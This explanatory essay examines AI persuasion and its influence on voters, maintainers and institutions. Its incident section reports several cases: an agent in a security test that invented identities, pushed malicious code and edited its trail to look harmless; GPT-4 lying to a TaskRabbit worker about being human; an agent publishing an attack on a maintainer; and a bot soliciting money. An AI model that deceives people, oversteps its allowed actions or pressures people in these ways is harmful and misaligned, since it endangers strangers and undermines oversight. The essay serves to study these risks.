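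A 0.6 pp shift in attitudes does not necessarily change 0.6% of votes. Suppose people rate two candidates on a single scale from 0 to 100 and vote based on which side of 50 they fall. If ratings are spread evenly, moving everyone 3 points toward one candidate changes 3% of votes. But in a divided country, 90% of voters might be within 10 points of either end, with the other 10% spread evenly between. The same shift then changes less than 0.4% of votes, because most people are still firmly on their original side.

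The same average can also come from large shifts among a few voters. If one voter in 20 moves by 60 points and nobody else moves, the average shift is still 3 points, but up to 5% of votes could change. To estimate how many votes would change, researchers need to know who moved and how close they were to changing sides.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on people's attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on their behaviour, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So the method that changes opinions best may be a poor way to get people to vote or protest. The donation experiment used a narrower kind of information, about what a small gift would achieve.

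### Everyday use

The 5% assumption makes sense for a campaign that has to find its own audience. It could be far too low for a chatbot that people already use for work, homework and advice, because users start those conversations themselves. Some ask about politics, and many more ask about subjects where a slight bias could affect what they do.

Suppose half the population uses an assistant that leans towards one side of an issue, and it shifts their views a tenth as much as the deliberate persuaders did. The average shift across the population is 0.5 × 1.29 pp, or about 0.6 pp, the same as in the 5% campaign. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the true effect could be zero for people who never raise the subject. But other users might return to the subject many times, which could offset some of the decay.

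A consistent bias in a popular assistant would be fairly easy to discover, since anyone could ask it the same question a thousand times and compare the answers. An assistant that slanted its advice only for certain people or at certain moments would be much harder to detect.

### When both sides have a chatbot

In the persuasion experiments, usually nobody argued against the AI. Real campaigns have opponents, who can use the same technology. If one side reached 5% of the population and the other reached 4%, and one side's effect were subtracted from the other's, the immediate shift would fall from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.1. The shift could be even smaller, because the campaign experiments suggest that people are harder to persuade once they have heard both sides.

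None of these trials had two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person. The nearest evidence comes from *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, debated 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters gave it the win in 51.2% of 100 debates. They generally rated it higher than the people for qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for how convincing it was. Because the model was older and the task was different, the result can't show how much of a newer model's advantage would remain if someone argued against it, but it suggests that an AI may do less well when someone argues back.

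If AI's main advantage is the quantity of information it supplies, two sides with equally good AI should be able to make equally many claims. The listener would then have twice as many claims to judge and no better way to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could shift to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions the models will argue for. A company could influence a contest by letting its model argue well for one side and badly for the other, even if both campaigns paid the same.

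That power is limited because a campaign could download one of the small models used in the 2025 experiments and train it to argue for any position. But this also makes it harder for any company or government to keep persuasive AI away from people who would misuse it.

Equal access to AI would also do little to balance private conversations. A political campaign is public enough for opponents to notice and reply, but an executive who asks an assistant whether to approve a contract usually hears only one answer, and nobody on the other side knows there is anything to argue against.

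## What AI agents have done with words among real people

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each AI system what to argue, and participants had agreed to take part. In July 2026, AI agents in a government security test began writing to strangers on the internet, although nobody had asked them to contact anyone.

### Invented identities in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well agents can attack computer systems by giving them practice networks to break into. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a comparison of two such networks in which seven models made 122 attempts to solve a security challenge set by AISI, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of those attempts, agents went beyond the practice network and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

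The most serious actions involved an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, with people called maintainers deciding which changes to accept. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

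The agent also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. An agent had more success with public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had left behind.

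The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the activity came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible, but some agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge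 properly.

AISI is also unsure when the agent recognised that it was acting in the real world, and how far it took the maintainer to be part of a fictional exercise. AISI's analysis so far has found evidence both ways. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging what the agent was trying to do, but less for the claim about influence, because the maintainer received the same messages either way.

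### A hired worker and a false excuse

A much weaker model, GPT-4, had already deceived a stranger in a test that became public in 2023. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (later METR), reproduces the exchange. ARC Evals told GPT-4 to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The evaluators gave GPT-4 a false name and a payment card with a $250 balance.

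GPT-4 wrote a clear job description and offered $20, and the worker opened the account. But GPT-4 couldn't solve the CAPTCHA required to log in. It proposed passing the problem to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, so GPT-4 asked the worker, who solved one.

The website then presented a second puzzle, and the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer. The puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 entered the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

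The evaluators chose the goal and the false name, and one of them operated the web browser for GPT-4, but nobody suggested the lie. The lie also mattered less than retellings imply, because the worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle for ordinary pay before asking whether the client was a robot. The worker had little reason to investigate a client who wanted a few more minutes of help, whereas the maintainer in the AISI case was responsible for the project and could read the code.

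### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh by criticising him in public. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent had offered a change to make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh had rejected it because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new contribution, and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from.

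The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the opening, where the agent complained that he had turned down the code only because an AI agent wrote it. The agent then posted a link in the matplotlib discussion with the message "Judge the code, not the coder", according to software developer Willison's blog (2026).

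Shambaugh tells his side in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too unreliable to be worthwhile. The attack had more effect on onlookers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account or the full discussion. His estimate is only an impression, but it fits the evidence from election campaigns that people are easier to persuade before they have heard the other side.

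Shambaugh was also well placed to respond because he already knew how such agents worked, recognised that he was dealing with one, and had time to start writing a reply the same day. A maintainer who thought an obsessive person had written the post might have been frightened enough to give in.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator supervised it day to day with short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Afterwards, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, and it kept running for another six days.

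A plain English file described the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to get around a model's safety training.

The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent's account was active day and night for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours in, after research and writing that seemed too fast for a person. But the operator could have sent a message at any point, and nobody has verified the operator's story. Willison notes that an agent like this might do this by itself, but a person could also easily prompt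 it to.

The post also doesn't show that the agent wanted to hurt anyone. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found sentences elsewhere on the agent's blog with the topic and main finding left blank. An agent that writes a formulaic blog post about every event would also write one about a rejection. Such a post could still damage someone's reputation.

### A bot that asked for money

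Truth Terminal, a bot on the social network X, got much more from its readers. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, created it by further training an openly available model on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The bot posted jokes and musings, and sometimes asked for money. According to DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, it wrote that it could use money for its own processor, "financial security" and a gift to its creator. In July 2024 the technology investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

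That October, cryptocurrency traders created a token inspired by the bot's posts. Its price rose steeply, and the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal were soon worth more than a million dollars, according to the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that the bot endorsed the token after its launch, contrary to the popular story that an AI system invented a currency and made itself rich. It also reports Ayrey's acknowledgement that the bot often relies on human discretion. He told CIP that he chooses among different continuations of its text, so it is hard to tell how much of the bot's appeal comes from his editing.

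The people who supplied the money also had their own reasons. Andreessen called his payment an unconditional grant for independent AI research. Burt Helm, writing for The Information, reports that the bot had only a few dozen followers until Andreessen began chatting with it in public. The attention of one rich and famous reader therefore attracted many others. The traders could hope to profit from the token without believing anything the bot wrote.

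Ayrey says the bot also persuaded him to act on its behalf, through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He knows the system better than anyone, but he benefits from its reputation for being persuasive. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, places the project somewhere between performance art, unconventional AI research and a scheme to push up the price of an asset before selling it. Part of the attraction was surely the novelty of a bot asking for money, and a bot that tried it after many others had would probably get much less.

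### How often it happens, and how often it works

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. The GPT-4 test, for example, showed that a model can deceive a stranger without being told to. But we can learn very little from these cases about how often such things happen or succeed, because people heard about them for being unusual. Suppose 10,000 bots ask the public for money and one receives $50,000. The news story would be the same if only ten bots had asked, although the success rate would be a thousand times higher.

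Successful deception can also stay hidden. The TaskRabbit worker had no way of knowing that the client was an AI system, and a maintainer who approved malicious code might never find out. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but this is only mildly reassuring for the same reason. Publicity exaggerates how often strange incidents happen, while undetected successes make agents look less effective than they are, and nobody knows which distortion is larger.

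The AISI incident is the most useful case for estimating frequency, because investigators searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs. This rate would poorly predict its behavior in other settings, even with the same filters off. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The lack of incidents among the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even with independent runs, a true rate of 6% would produce no incidents in 44 runs about 7% of the time.

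The worker and Andreessen agreed to requests that were small by their own standards and needed no one else's approval. The maintainers, who had a duty to protect their projects, refused. This difference is only a hint from four selected cases, but it bears on the argument that an AI system needs only a modest advantage over a few decision-makers. People with the authority to approve important decisions often have more reason and more means to check a request than a stranger in a chat does.

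### Operators, suppliers and models

When an AI system's words influence people, the direction of that influence can come from the operator, the supplier or the model. The operator deploys the system and writes its instructions. The supplier is the company that trained the model, which affects the positions the model will argue for and the requests it will refuse. The model may also develop an aim that neither of them chose.

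Suppose a travel assistant keeps recommending the same airline. The travel agency that runs it may have instructed it to, the model supplier's training may have made it favour that airline, or the model may be pursuing an aim of its own. The customer sees the same recommendation in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Publishing the agency's instructions would reveal only the agency's influence. Comparing answers from several suppliers' models might expose a bias from one company's training. An aim of the model's own would be the hardest to find, especially if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

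In the GPT-4 test and the AISI incident, the operators set the goals and the models came up with deception as a way to reach them. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The cases show that an operator can cause deception unintentionally by setting a goal and leaving the methods open, but they are not evidence that either model had its own long-term plans for people.

AISI gave the same kinds of challenge to models from different companies, so its comparison also offers some evidence about suppliers. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's training may have made it more prone to overstep, or it may have been more capable, since a weaker model might give up before inventing a plausible identity. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

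MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so no company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem. Shambaugh adds that companies have even less control over open models that people run on their own computers.

In that case, it is also hard to separate the operator's instructions from the model's aims, because the agent could edit its own personality file and may have been following instructions it wrote itself. The operator did not know when the combative lines about not standing down and supporting free speech had appeared or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, and others look machine-written. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

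### Persuasion nobody asked for

Researchers can test for unrequested persuasion more carefully in an experiment than by studying an incident, because they know exactly what instructions the model received. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. A simulated user expressed doubt about each of 600 claims, which ranged from harmless facts to incitements to violence. The researchers did not tell the model to persuade anyone. Another AI model then judged whether each reply tried to persuade the user of the claim.

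The unmodified model argued for 91% of the harmless factual claims, which a user with a mistaken belief would probably want. But it also argued for 23% of the conspiracy theories and 25% of the claims in favour of weakening human control over AI.

Chang and colleagues then tried to change this behaviour in two ways. One was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations while it writes, to push it towards a trait. They steered the model towards being evil, flattering users or making things up, and separately towards persuasion, but none of these reliably increased its attempts to persuade.

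The other method was further training, and that had a large effect. One copy of the model learned from malicious replies. Another learned from 1,014 arguments about uncontroversial subjects, after the researchers had removed every argument meant to deceive. The table gives the percentage of claims that each version argued for:

| Type of claim | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on malicious replies |
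|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control over AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The model trained on malicious replies also largely stopped arguing for harmless factual claims, doing so for only 6% of them. The result of training on harmless persuasion is more relevant to ordinary business, because a company could easily train a model on honest sales arguments and end up with one that promotes conspiracy theories, which neither the supplier nor the operator would have asked for.

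The replies suggest that the model trained on harmless persuasion learned to take a side, and then did so even on subjects where taking a side can do harm. When a user doubted that fresh juice tastes better than bottled juice, the original model replied that both views had merit, while the trained model insisted that fresh juice was better.

The study covers one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and no human checked the AI judge's decisions. It measured attempts to persuade, so it gives no evidence that anyone would have changed their mind. The scoring also left out arguments against a claim, so a model that tried hard to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory would have been scored as making no attempt to persuade.

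These results also come from the model's first reply, so they don't show whether it had an aim or only a habit of arguing. A system with an aim would keep pursuing it and change its approach when one method failed. The agent in the AISI incident did this when a maintainer obstructed it, but its goal came from AISI. The model Chang and colleagues studied argued for positions nobody had assigned to it, but they did not test whether it would persist.

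## How far institutions already act on machine-written text

AI-written text can have influence without persuading anyone. When an official asks a model to draft a rule and then signs the draft, the model's choices become part of the rule, whether or not the model has an aim of its own.

### From a draft to a rule

In late 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law written by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. By his account, it added two provisions he had not asked for, a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter and free water for residents if the city missed it. He submitted the draft unchanged, all 36 members approved it, and he revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it became law.

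A machine-written draft usually goes through four steps, and a check can fail at each:

1. A model writes the draft. Any request leaves gaps, such as the length of a deadline, and the model fills them. The person who asked can compare the draft with what they wanted, but it is easier to notice a bad clause than a missing one.
2. A person with standing approves it. This check fails if they have no time to read it or don't know enough to object. Rosário's colleagues also had no idea that they were checking a machine's work.
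3. The text takes effect. People it harms can complain or go to court, but they may not bother if each of them loses only a little.
4. Later drafts build on it. Other officials copy the wording, and developers train new models on it. Someone could trace a bad clause to its source, but official documents rarely record who or what wrote each part.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example of text feeding back into models. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, and their accounts ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but a phrase in a widely copied regulation could spread the same way.

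### Measuring AI use in official documents

Soon after ChatGPT's release, machine-assisted writing became common in consumer complaints, job advertisements, and company and government press releases, and it later spread to parliaments. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, examined written statements to the British parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament.

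They built a simple detector for each language. It gives every word and pair of neighbouring words a weight, positive if LLMs use it more than people do and negative if they use it less. It then adds up the weights of everything in a text:

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the number of times the first word or pair appears, w₁ is its weight, and α is a constant. The detector classifies the text as machine-written if s is zero or more. To set the weights, the researchers took 1,400 texts per language from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT. They had an LLM summarise each one, then had LLMs write a new text from the summary, as a busy politician might.

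The table shows the share of documents the detectors flagged:

| | Britain, 2021 | Britain, January to April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The early figures are a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because hardly anyone could have used an LLM to write these documents then. False alarms at that rate would explain very little of the recent figures. A change in official style could explain more, but the style of Britain's new government is probably not the main cause. That government took office in July 2024, and the share of British statements flagged as a whole stayed below 0.3% through 2025 and only jumped in 2026.

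The researchers searched the documents for any mention of AI help and found none. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling such documents, but its advice isn't binding.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 American and Chinese government documents through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged almost nothing from 2021. In the first four months of 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones. The highest American score was 10%, for an army journal of essays, while White House science announcements and official notices about AI rules showed no sign of AI-written text. The highest Chinese score was 13%, for the internet regulator that writes many of the country's rules on generative AI.

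These figures are tentative. Some samples were tiny, including one of only five White House documents from 2026, and there are few independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. Even an accurate detector could not show whether an LLM had shaped the Chinese regulator's policy or only polished the wording of its announcements.

### Correcting for what detectors miss

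Subtracting false alarms is only half of the correction, because detectors also miss machine-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a detector's score as a noisy measurement and not as a label. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

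*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of one medical journal's articles in March 2025, compared with up to 2.2% in months before ChatGPT became popular. It also flagged 40% of the papers whose authors admitted using an LLM. If the false positive rate is roughly 2.2% and the detector catches roughly 40% of machine-written articles, the true share of such articles is (0.112 − 0.022) / (0.40 − 0.022), or about 24%, more than twice the flagged share. The 40% is the least certain figure, because some of those authors may have used the LLM only to fix their grammar.

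*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, finding signs of LLM help in almost 90% of papers in a large biomedical archive by the end of 2025. This figure counts any detectable help, including light editing, and depends on an estimate of how people would have written in 2025 without LLMs. It would be too high if scientists had picked up words from reading LLM text and used them in their own writing, but the paper argues that such changes in vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effects of direct editing. The paper also cites a publisher's mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of respondents said they used LLMs to help them write.

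These percentages show how many opportunities for influence exist, but they don't measure influence itself. An LLM can correct the spelling throughout a regulation without changing any rule, while a single deadline it suggests may change what thousands of people have to do.

### Lawsuits, invented cases and judges' drafts

Filing a lawsuit is unusual among official acts because almost anyone can do it, and a court then has to respond. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. Before ChatGPT's release, people without lawyers brought 11.3% of the cases, and this share was barely rising. Afterwards it averaged 16.9% and grew by about three percentage points a year. Cases brought without lawyers rose from about 4,150 per quarter to 6,420, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly.

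This timing alone can't show that AI caused the rise, so Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. He used complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold for flagging one as AI-drafted. Among later complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the excess of flagged complaints over the pre-ChatGPT rate was 13.9%. The flagged complaints cited more legal sources and came more often from people with no earlier lawsuit in the sample.

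Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. The text itself may not have hurt their chances, because AI may have encouraged people with weak cases to sue. Judges and clerks still had to spend time reading each complaint before rejecting it.

Lawyers have also submitted AI-written text, sometimes without checking it. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Such mistakes are good evidence that lawyers rely on AI-written text, because anyone who had looked up the cases would have found that they did not exist. They are also evidence that checking by opposing lawyers works. Those lawyers look up the cases cited against them and gain from finding a mistake, and nobody can seriously dispute whether a case exists.

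Most problems with a legal text are harder to catch than an invented citation. A brief can cite only real cases and still leave out the most important one, and a summary can be accurate in every sentence but put one side's best argument near the end. The known examples of invented citations also exclude any that nobody noticed.

Judges can also miss errors in machine-written drafts from their own staff. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one draft and a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, on the other. The rulings took effect because the judges had the authority to issue them, and lawyers in the cases caught the errors. A party without a lawyer would not have had that protection.

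AI can influence officials without leaving a trace in a document. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. If an answer changed his mind and he then wrote a speech himself, a detector of AI-written text could not find that influence.

### How drafts and advice affect the people who use them

The second step, approval, protects people only if the person who approves a draft still has a view of their own. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that suggested their next few words, and the researchers had set it up to favour one answer. Those people were more likely to argue for that answer, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved towards it.

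People may also approve text without taking it in. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of the 54 participants wrote essays with an LLM. In the early sessions, 83% of the LLM users could not recall a sentence from the essay they had just produced. The groups were small, and students care less about an essay written for an experiment than ministers care about a new law. But a minister who signs dozens of documents a week may not remember them any better.

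In principle, explanations could help, since a person who sees the reasons for a recommendation can judge whether they are good. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant saw facts about 20 individuals and made a prediction about each, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation of that prediction, and others got one in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

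People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. The reason seems to be that explanations made them follow wrong predictions more often too. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people 3 percentage points more likely to follow its right answers and 7 points more likely to follow its wrong ones (invented figures). The change in their accuracy is:

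0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0

The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people noticed the exaggeration. Most official advice is written in the same calm, reasonable-sounding style as the neutral explanations.

The effect was modest, and the analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory. The participants were amateurs with no responsibility for the result, and an experienced teacher might know which explanations to distrust. But the participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas an official who follows bad policy advice may not find out for years.

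### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Experiments create the situations they study, so they can't show how often people hand their judgment to an AI system in daily life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people doing this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

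By one definition, an interaction disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs or value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. For example, a woman might know a forest well and want to protect it from a plan to clear it, but have no time to write to the planning authority. If she asks an AI system to write for her and the letter misstates her position, her action no longer expresses her values. The authority will also count the letter as her opinion.

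Researchers can't see a user's real values in a chat, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had another Claude model rate each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer.
- There were signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The study found no such signs for value judgments.
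- Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

In the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that they were the victim of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, people asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

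Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. That figure depends heavily on accurate ratings, because if the rating model wrongly labelled even 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the total. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The method also misses cases, because the initial filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret taking advice may never return to the chat to say so.

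Two other findings are more worrying than the rates. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had sent feedback on, though the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversations users chose to send feedback on had changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models mainly on users' immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

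Official work probably looks more like the software conversations than the ones about relationships, which would make this kind of harm rarer. But the data come from a consumer product, so they show little about how a ministry uses AI. The study treats competition as a greater concern. If people who rely heavily on AI get more done than people who work alone, employers may prefer them even when the work expresses their values less well.

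### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies. Like Critch's story of automated companies, their argument needs no AI system that plots to take over. It goes as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't run without their work.
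3. If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive.

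Governments need taxes from workers, so they have a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that taxes AI companies to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can give their citizens less attention. Similarly, a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons would remove that limit.

Machine-written law is a smaller part of the argument. Politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and for explanations of existing law. They would still vote on laws, and citizens would still elect them, but more of the laws' content would come from AI. If the law became too complicated to read without AI, citizens would need similar systems to find out their rights.

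*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A parliament in which 6% of motions are machine-written still depends on its citizens for taxes, police and nearly everything else. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers, that dependence would continue to protect people.

### Would competition, courts and voters prevent it?

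One objection is that institutions already have strong reasons to check machine-written text before it takes effect, because people can punish them for serving them badly. Customers can leave a bank whose AI system gives bad advice, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and voters can remove a government that lets machines write foolish laws. The fines for citing invented cases are a small example of such punishment.

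Kulveit and colleagues reply that these forces protect people only while they depend on people. Competition may drive out companies whose staff review every decision, as in Critch's story. Customers can punish a company only if they have money, and most get it from jobs. Companies that face lawsuits can lobby for weaker laws, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Voters may rely on AI for their news, and the government they elect may rely on it for advice.

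Using one system to repair another can also move the problem into the system doing the repair. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money, but they would rely for it on a state that no longer depended on them.

Evidence from the courts supports both sides. *Visible to the Court* (2026) collected 559 American federal court opinions involving AI, whose number had more than doubled since 2023. Judges mostly handled the disputes with existing law, so the legal system could respond without new statutes. But the cases did not match the pattern of documented AI harms. Courts act only when somebody sues, and few people will sue over a slightly worse rule that affects everyone.

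The tobacco example supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. The industry delayed action for decades, but doctors, voters and courts still had enough power to prevail, and many governments eventually banned tobacco advertising, raised taxes and restricted smoking in public. The reply to the objection therefore depends on how quickly people lose their economic importance. Over fifty years, they would have many elections in which to respond while their votes still count, but over five, they may notice the problem only when they have little bargaining power left.

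### When shared wording becomes influence, and when it becomes control

Suppose 300 towns need a speed limit for electric scooters. On their own, their officials would choose limits from 10 to 25 kilometres per hour. Instead, they all ask the same model for a draft, and 240 towns adopt its suggestion of 15. The model has influenced the result, even though each council can defend its choice and nobody has argued with anyone.

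Similar wording alone would not prove this. The model might suggest 15 because most towns had already chosen it, in which case many of the 240 would have picked the same limit anyway. A change in the model would be a better test. If the developer released a new version that suggested 20, and towns that wrote their rules afterwards mostly chose 20, the limit would clearly depend on the model. The supplier could then change the law in hundreds of places by adjusting a default, perhaps without knowing it.

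Even this would be influence, not control, because any council could change its limit at the next meeting. It would become control only if most councils could not, perhaps because they no longer had anyone able to write or judge a rule, or because the scooter rules were so entangled with other machine-written rules that nobody dared to change them.

Using AI to check AI-written text could bring this closer. Suppose a model puts a harmful clause in 10% of its drafts, and a reviewer misses one in ten of those. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 1% of drafts pass with a harmful clause. If the reviewer relies on the same model, and it doesn't flag its own harmful clauses, nearly 10% could pass. The town's reviewer could still reject drafts, but she would almost never see a reason to.

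The offices measured so far seem a long way from depending on LLMs to write. Before 2022, British and Swedish politicians and their staff wrote their documents without LLMs, and many of those people still work there. They could go back to writing everything themselves next week, though it would take some extra hours. Going back will be harder once most staff have never done the job without AI.
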